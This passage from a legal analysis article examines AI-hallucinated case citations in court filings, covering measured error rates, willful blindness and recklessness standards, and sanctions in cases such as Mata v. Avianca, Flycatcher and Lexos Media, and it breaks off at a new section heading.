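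Recklessness falls somewhere in that range, but an error rate alone can't establish it. The Code requires that the person be aware of the risk, that the risk be substantial, and that the lapse be gross. Simons notes that the Code leaves "substantial" undefined, though the word must mean less than "highly probable". What counts as substantial presumably varies with the stakes, since a 2% chance of sending an innocent person to prison is more serious than a 2% chance of a wrong page number.

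At an error rate of 0.1%, a lawyer who skips checking to save $300 and takes on an expected loss of $990 has acted unreasonably, but not grossly so. At 2%, the expected loss is more than 50 times the cost of checking. A lawyer who knew that and still didn't check would have trouble denying recklessness.

Specific warning signs can still make an error highly probable, but they too become weaker evidence as models improve. Suppose a lawyer searches for an AI-generated citation in a free database that lacks 1% of genuine cases, and finds nothing. If an older model fabricates 2% of its citations, then among 10,000 citations the search would fail for all 200 fakes and for 98 genuine cases, so a failed search would mean a 67% chance of a fake. If a newer model fabricates 0.1%, the search would fail for 10 fakes and about 100 genuine cases, and the chance would be only 9%. A lawyer who understood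 these odds and deliberately avoided looking further could be willfully blind with the older model, but probably only reckless or negligent with the newer one.

### Knowing the rate and suspecting the output

Someone who knows how often a chatbot errs may still seem to know nothing about a particular brief it wrote. Legal scholars call this the problem of statistical knowledge. In a standard example, a construction company knows from accident figures that a huge project will almost certainly kill somebody, but few people would say that it knowingly kills the worker who dies.

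Enoch and Fisher approach statistical evidence through sensitivity, the requirement that a belief must respond to the truth to count as knowledge. Roughly, a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. If a lawyer believes that a brief contains a fake citation only because 88% of such briefs do, the belief is not sensitive, because the lawyer would believe the same of a brief in which every citation was genuine. The belief would be sensitive if the lawyer had instead noticed that the judge named in one of the cases retired before the supposed date of the decision, since a genuine citation would not have raised that doubt.

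This is a good reason to deny that the lawyer actually knows the citation is fake. It is a weaker objection to finding willful blindness, because *Global-Tech* requires only a belief that a fact is highly probable, and a statistic can support that belief. The construction company also differs from the lawyer because it cannot look up which worker will die, and it may have taken every reasonable precaution. The citation is already fake when the lawyer signs the brief, and a quick search would reveal it.

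It is harder to say whether the lawyer ever applied the statistic to this brief. Simons imagines a driver who is so absorbed in conversation that he fails to notice a pedestrian. The driver admits he knew that he pays much less attention to the road when he is engrossed in talk. Simons hesitates to call him reckless, because the same reasoning could make almost every careless lapse reckless. Similarly, if knowing that AI systems hallucinate counted as awareness of a risk in every document, hardly any user who failed to check would be merely negligent.

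A firm that considers the risk of errors and then adopts a policy of sending out AI-written reports unread was aware of the risk when it chose the policy, unlike the distracted driver.

### Measured error rates

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o models from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing a fake at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a fake becomes more likely than not once the brief cites 11 cases. Knowing the GPT-5.1 rate might alone give a lawyer enough suspicion for willful blindness,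 though probably few lawyers know any such rate.

These rates are lower bounds, because Liu and colleagues counted only citations that led to no case or to a case with a different name. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a real citation may still fail to support the claim. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, an error that checking whether the case exists would not catch. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which raises n, and those cases are less famous and so harder to verify.

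Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering are more accurate than general chatbots but still make errors. Demir cites evaluations in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, against at least 58% for general-purpose models. The 58% figure is out of date. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), it comes from a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4, and models have improved greatly since, although prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

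The 17% to 33% figure also can't be used as p, because it counts whole answers, including those that misuse a real source. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes the same figure as a rate of fabricated citations, which makes the tools sound worse than they are. The paper also argues that reported hallucination rates depend on how complete the reference database is.

Demir's own test, from October 2026, covers newer models, though mostly small and cheap ones. Each model read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several holdings the court had cited a case for, or answered that none fitted. In 1,670 items the correct holding was missing, and the text-generating models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time. These error rates are for a difficult situation, not for citations in general. But if the right authority were missing for one legal point in twenty, even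 the best of these models would be wrong on about 2% of all points for this reason alone.

A lawyer's own experience is a poor substitute for such studies. A lawyer who checks 100 AI-generated citations and finds them all genuine can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. To be as confident that it is below 0.1%, the lawyer would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

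Software can do some of the checking. A GPT-5 checking agent built by Liu and colleagues caught 84.4% of the errors in a test set of 1,300 excerpts, though only 52.8% of the wrong page references. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. False alarms add work. The most cautious model in Demir's test wrongly rejected 26% of the items that had a correct holding. At that rate, a lawyer checking a brief with 20 sound citations would have to look up about five of them.

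### A formula for what a company could have known

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure what a company knows. It scores each procedure by which the company could establish a fact:

score = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − total error)

T is the procedure's expected time, and τ is a reference time that depends on the context. The speed term is close to 1 for a very quick procedure and falls to one half when T equals τ. Total error combines the chance r of failing to retrieve the right record, the chance g that an AI system generates something false, and the chance v of a mistake in verification. If these errors are independent, total error is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v), by the same reasoning as for the 20 citations.

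The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure. If that score exceeds a threshold, the law could treat the company as having constructive knowledge, meaning it ought to have known the fact. Actual knowledge requires the company to have run the procedure. For Perrier, willful blindness means deliberately refusing to run a procedure that is so reliable and needs so few resources that its score is close to 1.

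The landlord whose office manager sent the bakery a false date for the roof would score very high. Checking the maintenance log takes two minutes, so the speed term, with a reference time of one hour, is 1 / (1 + 2/60), or about 0.97. Suppose the log omits 1% of roof repairs and a reader misunderstands it 1% of the time. The check uses no AI, so g is zero, and total error is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. The score is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.95.

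That score would be the same whether the manager strongly suspected the date was wrong, trusted the AI system completely or never thought about the roof, because the formula has no term for suspicion. It measures only how easily the manager could have found the truth. If a court used the score alone, an innocent oversight would count as willful blindness whenever the check was easy.

Perrier's discussion is better than the formula in this respect. Perrier mentions that willful blindness requires awareness of a high probability, and both of his examples include a reason for suspicion. In one, a regulator has told a financial firm that certain transaction patterns point to sanctions evasion, and a senior manager tells staff not to run new searches, although a query could find the patterns in seconds. In the other, a data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect in a drug trial, and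 her manager, afraid of losing regulatory approval, tells her not to investigate with a simple statistical test. The warning and the instruction not to look make both examples convincing cases of willful blindness. Without them, a high score would suggest negligence at most.

The definition has other weaknesses. Perrier describes the neglected procedure as very quick "and/or" very reliable, but the score is a product, so it approaches 1 only if both are true. An instant check that is wrong half the time scores 0.5. The score also depends heavily on the reference time. If that were one minute instead of one hour, the log's score would drop from 0.95 to 0.33, though nothing about the log or the manager would have changed.

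On Perrier's account, a company is reckless if it uses a system despite clear evidence that the system is unreliable. Perrier gives the example of a self-driving car maker that deploys its vision system in snow, knowing that it validated the system only on sunny-weather data and that the error rate in simulated winter conditions is high.

The score would be more useful as one part of a test for willful blindness. A court would first have to find that someone thought an error highly probable. The score could then help show why that person did not check, since there are few innocent reasons for skipping a two-minute look at a log. In a negligence case, the ease of checking matters regardless of what anyone suspected, but so does the size of the possible harm. Perrier's model can account for that harm only through the threshold, and Perrier leaves the choice of thresholds to future research.

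## When an unchecked court filing becomes bad faith

When American judges find invented cases in a brief, they ask whether the lawyer made a reasonable effort to check and, before imposing the heaviest sanctions, whether the lawyer acted in bad faith. They rarely calculate how likely the errors were. Judges' different sanctioning powers require different states of mind, so a judge can sanction a careless lawyer under one power but not another.

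### Three sources of sanctions

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in a federal trial court, or later argues for it, certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the rule requires lawyers at least to read the cases they cite, and so to confirm that the cases exist.

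An opponent who wants a Rule 11 sanction must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, a period known as the safe harbor. If the lawyer does neither, the judge applies an objective test. A judge can also start the process by ordering the lawyer to explain why no sanction should follow (an order to show cause). The lawyer then gets no safe harbor, and the appeals courts disagree about which test applies. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that most of them keep the objective test, while the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct akin to contempt of court. Only the Second Circuit has expressly required subjective bad faith. Judges have started most of the Rule 11 cases about hallucinations, so the outcome can depend on which test the circuit uses.

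A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets courts charge lawyers for the extra costs and fees they cause by multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". The Second Circuit requires bad faith, while several other appeals courts accept reckless disregard of a lawyer's duties. The statute is aimed at lawyers who drag out litigation, so it is not well suited to filings that cite invented cases.

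Courts also have an inherent power, independent of any rule or statute, to punish abuse of their proceedings. They can use it to impose fines and suspensions, and even to enter judgment against the lawyer's client. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court said this power applies to people who act in bad faith, vexatiously, wantonly or for oppressive reasons. Courts generally require bad faith before they use it, but some define bad faith partly by what the lawyer should have known.

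### What Schwartz knew in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a kind of "super search engine". He asked it for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the treaty's time limit, and it generated fictitious ones.

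Schwartz was not admitted to practice in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers that Schwartz wrote. The table follows Judge Castel's findings in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | What happened | What Schwartz knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | LoDuca files the brief | He has only ChatGPT's excerpts of the cases, and may already have searched for one of them, "Varghese", without finding it |
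| March 15 | Avianca's lawyers report that they cannot find most of the cases, and list seven | An opponent has looked for the cases and implied that they do not exist |
| April 11 and 12 | Castel orders LoDuca to file copies of nine cases | The judge could not find them either |
| April 25 | LoDuca files an affidavit that attaches excerpts | He has failed to find "Varghese" and a second case, "Zicherman" |
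| May 4 | Castel issues an order to show cause | By his own account, he now begins to doubt ChatGPT |

Schwartz testified that when he read Avianca's objection in March, he assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere and that they were unpublished or hard to get. The April 25 affidavit disclosed that "Zicherman" could not be found, but not that Schwartz had also failed to find "Varghese" or that the cases all came from ChatGPT. The "Varghese" excerpt was also a warning, because it began with a claim over the death of George Varghese, turned into a suit by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT.

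Castel found that Schwartz acted in subjective bad faith in connection with the April affidavit. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable", he wrote. But by then Schwartz knew of facts that alerted him to a high probability that "Varghese" and "Zicherman" did not exist, and he had consciously avoided confirming it. That is the Second Circuit's test for willful blindness, which excuses people who actually believed the contrary. Schwartz claimed he had believed the cases were real because he could not imagine that ChatGPT would invent them. Castel rejected the claim because he, the opponent and Schwartz himself had all searched and found nothing.

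Castel's finding that Schwartz was aware of a high probability that "Varghese" was fake is convincing, but the finding that he avoided confirming it is less so. Schwartz had looked for the case, which is the opposite of avoiding the truth, and Castel did not identify anything he did in order to stay ignorant. Schwartz could easily have called the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, which had supposedly decided "Varghese", in March. The clerk later confirmed that the decision was not genuine, so a call could have established this. But what the affidavit left out is a stronger basis for finding bad faith. Schwartz knew that he had failed to find "Varghese" and gave the judge an excerpt of it without saying so, which was misleading whether or not he was willfully blind.

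Schwartz's account of questioning ChatGPT also changed. Screenshots showed that he had asked it whether "Varghese" was real and that it had answered yes. His first affidavit implied that he had asked before filing and had believed the answer. In June he wrote that he had asked only after the May order, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. The first version would have supported a defence of honest belief, but a question asked after the May order could not show what he believed when he filed. Castel treated the contradiction as further evidence of bad faith, along with Schwartz's claim that ChatGPT had merely supplemented his research, when it was the only source of his substantive arguments.

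Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and required letters to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He declined to use § 1927 because the fake cases, though harmful in several ways, had not caused delay. He also said the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's warning or his April orders.

### Making no inquiry at all

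LoDuca's position was different because he had read very little. He checked the March brief for style and grammar but read none of the cases, and he forwarded Avianca's reply to Schwartz without reading it. He testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus.

Castel held that an inadequate inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that LoDuca acted in subjective bad faith by signing and filing the brief without any inquiry. He thought this especially clear because LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and that the firm's research tools were limited.

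LoDuca's conduct on March 1 does not meet the high-probability test. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, and nothing in the findings suggests he knew Schwartz had used ChatGPT. One might expect a colleague who is out of his depth to miss or misread cases, but hardly to cite cases that do not exist. LoDuca had shown no curiosity, but in *Giovanetti* the Seventh Circuit did not consider that enough for willful blindness.

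The finding of bad faith makes more sense if it rests on LoDuca's signature. Castel cited an earlier decision that people can act in bad faith by claiming knowledge they know they do not have, an idea that also underlies Prosser's account of fraud. LoDuca had declared under penalty of perjury that the contents of the brief were true, and by signing it he also certified under Rule 11 that he had made a reasonable inquiry. He knew he had made none, so he knowingly misrepresented his own checking, even though he did not know the cases were fake.

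This reasoning would cover any lawyer who signs AI-written text unread, however much the lawyer trusts the software, but not a lawyer who honestly thinks that relying on a capable colleague is a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca could have made that argument in March, but hardly in April. By then the court had ordered him to provide copies of the cases, and he had sworn to an affidavit stating that one was missing and others might be incomplete. There is no evidence that he asked Schwartz any questions about this. He had also obtained extra time by telling the judge that he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was.

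Another judge in the same district reached a different result in *United States v. Cohen* (2024). Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, gave his own lawyer, David Schwartz, three fictitious cases for a motion, and Schwartz filed them without checking. Rodriguez recounts that Schwartz assumed another attorney working for Cohen had found the cases, and trusted her because of her reputation and skill. The judge found at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction, because a court in the Second Circuit must find bad faith to impose sanctions on its own initiative.

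*Cohen* is hard to reconcile with the finding about LoDuca's March brief. David Schwartz and LoDuca both relied on a colleague and checked nothing. Schwartz had better grounds for trust, since he thought the cases came from a respected trial lawyer, while LoDuca knew that his colleague was a novice in the field. That makes LoDuca more careless, but it does not show that he suspected anything. *Cohen* follows the high-probability test more faithfully. A federal court in Virginia later relied on *Cohen* in *Iovino v. Michael Stapleton Associates* (2024), finding no violation of Rule 11 where nothing suggested that counsel had meant to mislead.

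### Four decisions from 2026

In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla entered judgment against Affable because of its lawyer's citations. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, was defending Affable against a toy company's claim of trademark infringement. Of the 60 cases cited in his June 2025 brief, 14 did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant warned him by email, offered him time to correct the brief, and then informed the judge.

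Feldman's reply to the order to show cause compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. It also attributed a passage to *Mata* that came instead from a law firm's article. Two weeks before the hearing, he submitted a proposed brief that cited another nonexistent case.

At the hearing Feldman said he had run the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, but he admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial legal databases, at a bar association library, but said he had not had time to go. Failla found that he either knew or was aware of a high probability "that using AI as he did would generate faulty citations".

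This finding is about Feldman's method rather than any single citation, which seems right because a lawyer vouches for the whole brief. It is well supported for his later filings. If his method had an error rate of 14 in 60, and errors were independent, any new brief that cited three cases would more likely than not contain a fake. The finding is weaker for the first brief, which he filed before anyone had shown him how badly his method worked. Failla determined that he already knew of the risk by then, and his emails show he knew that his tools did not verify some kinds of citation. But a person can know of a risk without thinking an error highly probable, and Failla's opinion uses both standards without distinguishing them.

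Failla also allowed the lawyer who had exposed the errors to apply for his fees, and agreed that Feldman had unreasonably and vexatiously multiplied the proceedings under § 1927. This is consistent with Castel's refusal to use the statute in *Mata*, because Feldman's repeated filings and excuses had taken up months.

Less than two weeks later, Chief Judge Elrod (2026), writing for a Fifth Circuit panel in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, paid much less attention to what the lawyer, Heather Hersh, had suspected. Her brief contained 16 fabricated quotations, nearly all attributed to real decisions, and five other serious misstatements. She first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges looked up the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. When they asked her directly, she admitted using AI,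 but they did not believe her claim that she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs.

The panel accepted, at least provisionally, that Hersh first learned of the errors from its order. It made no express finding of bad faith and did not ask whether she had thought an error probable. It fined her $2,500 under its inherent power and a rule of appellate procedure that covers "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". The panel relied on both her failure to check and her evasive answers, and Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Her answers would support a finding of bad faith much better than the unchecked brief.

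The Sixth Circuit found bad faith in March, using a partly objective test. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in briefs by the lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli. The court ordered them to say whether they had used AI and how they had checked their citations. They refused, arguing among other things that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. The court therefore never found that AI had produced the fake cases. It did not need to, because lawyers must verify a citation whatever its source.

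The court first applied Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 38, which covers frivolous appeals and requires no intent. It then applied a three-part test for using its inherent power: the case is meritless, the lawyers "knew or should have known" this, and they had an improper motive. It reasoned on the second part that any reasonable attorney should know a case is meritless if the only authority for it is imaginary. This overstates the facts, since Bush acknowledged elsewhere in the opinion that some of the cited cases were real and that legitimate authority might have supported the appeal.

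The court found an improper motive because the lawyers had tried to force a result that the law did not allow. If citing a fake case is enough to show this, the motive requirement adds nothing, and a merely careless lawyer would meet the whole test. The two lawyers' defiance of the order is much better evidence. So is their history, since another court had suspended Irion for five years for lying to it while these appeals were under way. The Sixth Circuit fined them $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs.

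The fourth decision, *Ledoux v. Outliers*, came from the federal court in Tacoma, Washington, in a suit over a dietary supplement. In February, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI. By July she was apologising for dozens of inaccurate citations and blaming her unfamiliarity with two popular AI tools. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), a summary from the Washington State Bar Association, reports that she had not independently verified the citations and that a supposedly corrected filing repeated some of the errors her opponents had pointed out.

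The judge found that the lawyer's "blind trust in these programs was unfounded". If sincere, that trust would have defeated a charge of willful blindness, at least until her opponents warned her. Here it counted against her because the judge relied on a lawyer's duty to understand the technology she uses. The Rule 11 sanction was $3,000 and a requirement to certify in every later filing in the case that she had verified all the citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that in August the court also excluded one of her experts, whose report cited academic articles that AI had invented.

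### Contempt in England

English courts separate knowledge from carelessness more sharply. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a dispute about housing for a homeless man, and denied using AI to find them. The High Court reasoned that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, which can lead to prison. The court found grounds for contempt proceedings but chose not to begin them, partly because she was very junior, and referred her to her regulator.

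In the other case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The judges found no grounds for contempt proceedings because he had not known that the material was false. They still considered his failure to check a serious breach and referred him to his regulator too. His position was much like that of Cohen's lawyer, whom the court did not sanction. Courts that can respond to serious carelessness separately have less reason to broaden the definition of bad faith to cover it.

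### Whether publicity now supplies the awareness

According to Elrod, Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 239 cases on February 18, 2026 in which lawyers in the United States relied on AI hallucinations. That figure excludes judges, people who represent themselves, and all other countries, so it is not directly comparable to the 2,203 court matters in the tracker that Demir cites.

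Much of the apparent shift from subjective to objective standards in the 2026 decisions reflects differences between circuits. The "knew or should have known" test in *Whiting* comes from a 2010 decision that had nothing to do with AI, and in New York, Failla applied the same subjective test in 2026 that Castel had applied in 2023. The clearer change is in how judges respond when lawyers say they did not know that AI invents cases. Castel called the circumstances of *Mata* unprecedented. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, it no longer is. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on sanctions in Oregon, calls hallucinated citations an "increasingly known risk".

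Under an objective test, this publicity is almost enough to decide the question against a lawyer, even one who used good software. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), which Rodriguez describes, a lawyer had used an AI research tool from LexisNexis, a leading legal publisher. The judge held that using a reputable tool in good faith did not excuse the failure to check its output.

Under a subjective test, publicity is only evidence of what a lawyer knew. A judge may infer from it, much as *Farmer* allows, that the lawyer knew AI sometimes invents cases, but that general knowledge does not meet the high-probability test. Publicity also proves very little about a lawyer who does not realise that AI was involved, such as LoDuca in March 2023 or Cohen's lawyer.

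A specific warning is much stronger evidence. In *Mata*, *Flycatcher* and *Ledoux*, opponents pointed out the false citations before the judge issued an order to show cause. Once a lawyer has a list of cases that nobody can find, it is hard to keep believing they are real. Rule 11 covers this period too, because it applies to lawyers who keep arguing for a paper after they learn that it has no merit. A lawyer who was only careless when filing can therefore be in bad faith a few weeks later, even without writing anything new.

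To find bad faith, judges also rely heavily on lies and evasions after the errors are discovered, but this evidence needs more care. A lawyer who honestly trusted ChatGPT might lie about it afterwards out of embarrassment or fear for their career. The lie deserves punishment, but it is weak evidence of what the lawyer believed when filing the brief. The judges in *Fletcher* handled this fairly well. They accepted that Hersh had not known of the errors and sanctioned her partly for misleading them. A firm that is forthright with the court may avoid sanctions, and NWSidebar cites an Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025), as an example.

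### Should Rule 11 require bad faith?

Rodriguez proposes that the Rule 11 committee adopt an objective test for every sanctions case, including those that judges start themselves. He also recommends defining a reasonable inquiry into AI output. At a minimum, lawyers would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and review any AI-generated argument for logic and merit. Rodriguez would also abolish the 21-day safe harbor for hallucinations and let judges, on their own initiative, award legal fees to the other side.

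Rule 11 once required subjective bad faith, but its drafters abandoned that test in 1983 because it made courts reluctant to impose sanctions. The Second Circuit's 2003 decision in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* brought the test back for sanctions that judges initiate. The court relied on a 1993 drafters' note, which said such orders would ordinarily come only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Judge Underhill dissented, reading the note as a prediction of how judges would use the power rather than a limit on it.

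Rodriguez's other main argument is about deterrence. He fears that *Cohen* lets lawyers defend themselves by saying they honestly believed that fake cases were real, and he considers existing penalties too small and too uncertain. In the 50 federal cases he collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, although one lawyer had to pay $85,567.75 in fees and costs. The growing number of cases is weaker support for this argument than it seems, because lawyers' use of AI has grown too and nobody knows how many more fake citations they would have filed without the sanctions.

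One reason to keep the bad-faith requirement is that lawyers have no safe harbor when a judge initiates sanctions. They can avoid sanctions on an opponent's motion by withdrawing the paper, but not on a judge's own order, where the judge makes the accusation, finds the facts and sets the sanction. The majority in *Pennie* also worried that under a lower standard, lawyers would hold back legitimate submissions for fear that a judge might later find them unreasonable. The lawyers in that case had let a client file a statement that other evidence strongly discredited, and clients are sometimes right even when the evidence seems to be against them.

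That worry hardly applies to invented cases. No client benefits from a lawyer's freedom to cite a decision that does not exist, and checking whether one exists requires no difficult judgment. The worry applies much more to whether a real case supports an argument, since lawyers often disagree about that in good faith. An objective test limited to whether authorities exist and quotations are accurate would therefore meet most of Rodriguez's concerns and leave *Pennie* in place for everything else.

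Abolishing the safe harbor at the same time is harder to justify. Rodriguez objects that it forces an opponent who finds fake cases to wait 21 days before moving for sanctions, and lets the offender escape sanctions by withdrawing the cases. But the safe harbor gives the offender a strong reason to correct the brief quickly, before the judge relies on it. Without the safe harbor or the bad-faith requirement, a lawyer who made one honest mistake and corrected it the next day could still have to pay the other side's fees, unless the judge chose to be lenient.

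The bad-faith requirement also has a drawback that Rodriguez does not stress. Judges in New York who want to sanction a lawyer for serious carelessness on their own initiative must call it bad faith or do nothing under Rule 11. Castel found bad faith in LoDuca's March brief, while the judge in *Cohen* imposed no Rule 11 sanction. Under an objective test, both judges could have imposed a modest penalty for failing to make a reasonable inquiry, without deciding what the lawyer secretly suspected.

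## Who answers when several people handled the same filing

Often one lawyer drafts a brief, another supervises and a third files it, and each may assume that someone else has checked the citations. In *Mata*, Castel applied the rule that a judge must assess each lawyer's knowledge and conduct separately, without attributing one lawyer's knowledge to another. But he also applied Rule 11(c)(1), which makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyer's Rule 11 violation unless there are exceptional circumstances, whatever anyone else at the firm knew.

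After the scandal, the firm in *Mata* expanded its research subscription and arranged AI training, and its only equity partner accepted responsibility. Castel did not find exceptional circumstances that would excuse the firm. He made the firm and the two lawyers jointly and severally liable for the $5,000 penalty, so the court could collect the whole sum from any of them.

When a judge must find bad faith, the two rules can leave nobody responsible. Suppose an associate drafts a brief with a chatbot, honestly believing that the firm's paralegals check every citation. The partner who signs it knows that the paralegals stopped doing this last year, but honestly believes that the associate took the cases from a legal database. Together they know that unchecked AI output is going to court, yet neither has reason to suspect a fake citation. The judge cannot combine what they know, so neither has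 acted in bad faith, and there is no violation for which the firm could share responsibility. The exception is a judge who, like Castel, treats signing without any inquiry as bad faith in itself. An objective test avoids the problem because the judge considers only whether each signer made a reasonable inquiry.

### Five signatures and no check

The most detailed ruling on dividing blame within a legal team is *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Lexos was suing Overstock over patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with 30 years' experience, drafted Lexos's response. He asked ChatGPT for helpful cases, and later told it to act as a judge and write an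 order denying Overstock's motion. Judge Robinson counted eleven misstatements of legal authority in the response.

Seth didn't tell any of his colleagues that he had used ChatGPT. All five lawyers signed without checking the citations. The table shows how Robinson treated them. The figure for Cooper comes from Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*.

| Lawyer | Role | Conduct before filing | Sanction |
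|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Main drafter | Used ChatGPT twice and verified nothing | $5,000, removal from the case, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Joe | Lead lawyer and managing member of his firm | Did not read the brief | $3,000 and an order to set up checking procedures at his firm |
| Kula | Senior lawyer at Joe's firm | Did not read the brief and was abroad on holiday when it was filed | $3,000 |
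| Cooper | Local counsel | Read the brief on the day it was due but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Doell | Junior associate at Joe's firm | Made small edits, under instructions that did not extend to checking the law | None |

Robinson held that all five had violated Rule 11, because a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. She applied an objective test, so their good faith was no defence. The result could have been very different in New York, because the other four did not know that Seth had used AI, and Robinson accepted that Seth had not set out to deceive her. His mother and aunt were dying at the time. He said he had meant to check the cases but either believed he already had or was too distraught to remember. If that is true, he was careless and perhaps reckless, but not willfully blind.

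The fines roughly match each lawyer's part in the work. Doell had the least power to object, since his seniors had told him to make only minor edits to the work of a far more experienced lawyer. Cooper at least read the brief, and paid less than the two who did not. Remorse also affected the fines. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly reports that Cooper admitted he should have checked the citations, while Joe did not acknowledge any breach.

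Robinson held it against Cooper that he had once noticed and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft. This seems a weak reason for blame, because an incomplete citation is an ordinary slip that gives a lawyer little reason to expect invented cases in a colleague's next brief.

Joe and Kula also pointed out that their firm banned AI. Robinson replied that a ban without training, enforcement or any checking procedure gives little assurance, particularly when the firm works with outside lawyers whom the ban does not cover. She was equally unimpressed by Seth's promise never to use AI to find cases again. He was at fault for using a tool he did not understand and for not checking its output, and his promise addressed neither problem.

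If each of five lawyers who signed a brief independently had a 50% chance of checking the citations, the chance that nobody checked would be about 3%, so a judge might reasonably feel safer with five signatures than with one. In *Lexos*, the lawyers' decisions were far from independent, because Cooper relied on Seth and Doell, Kula relied on Seth, and Doell's seniors had not asked him to check. A nondelegable duty is meant to stop lawyers from leaving the checking to one another.

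### Supervisors and local counsel

Supervisors have had little success arguing that someone else wrote the brief. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), two lawyers told the court they had not drafted the motion that carried their names. According to LawFuel's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief*, Judge Rankin accepted that one of them might never have seen it. He still held that "blind reliance on another attorney" can violate Rule 11. He fined the two lawyers $1,000 each and the drafter $3,000.

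Claiming to have read the brief may not help either. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction With a Twist* describes a partner who blamed a trusted subordinate but said she had reviewed the brief before signing it. The judge thought she would have removed the fictitious citations if she had reviewed it. Under *Hill v. Workday* (2026), supervising lawyers should at least read and understand every pleading and check its citations.

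Taken literally, the standard in *Hill* would require a senior lawyer to repeat work that a competent junior has already done. A more sensible rule would let a supervisor rely on a colleague's check after asking who did it, how, and what it found. Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, and asking those questions is an inquiry. The supervisors in *Lexos* asked no such questions, so their case is a poor test of whether such reliance would be enough.

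A lawyer from another state usually needs the court's permission to appear in a case, and often needs a locally admitted lawyer to sign and file the papers. This local counsel may receive a long brief a few hours before the deadline, leaving little time to check it. Robinson thought that local counsel's role makes checking more important, because a familiar local signature lends the brief credibility.

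Other judges have been more lenient about the penalty. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Cooper could have said the same in Kansas, where he was fined $1,000. Receiving a brief late explains the failure to check it but doesn't justify it, since a lawyer who has no time to check can refuse to sign or ask for an extension.

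### When a firm escapes joint responsibility

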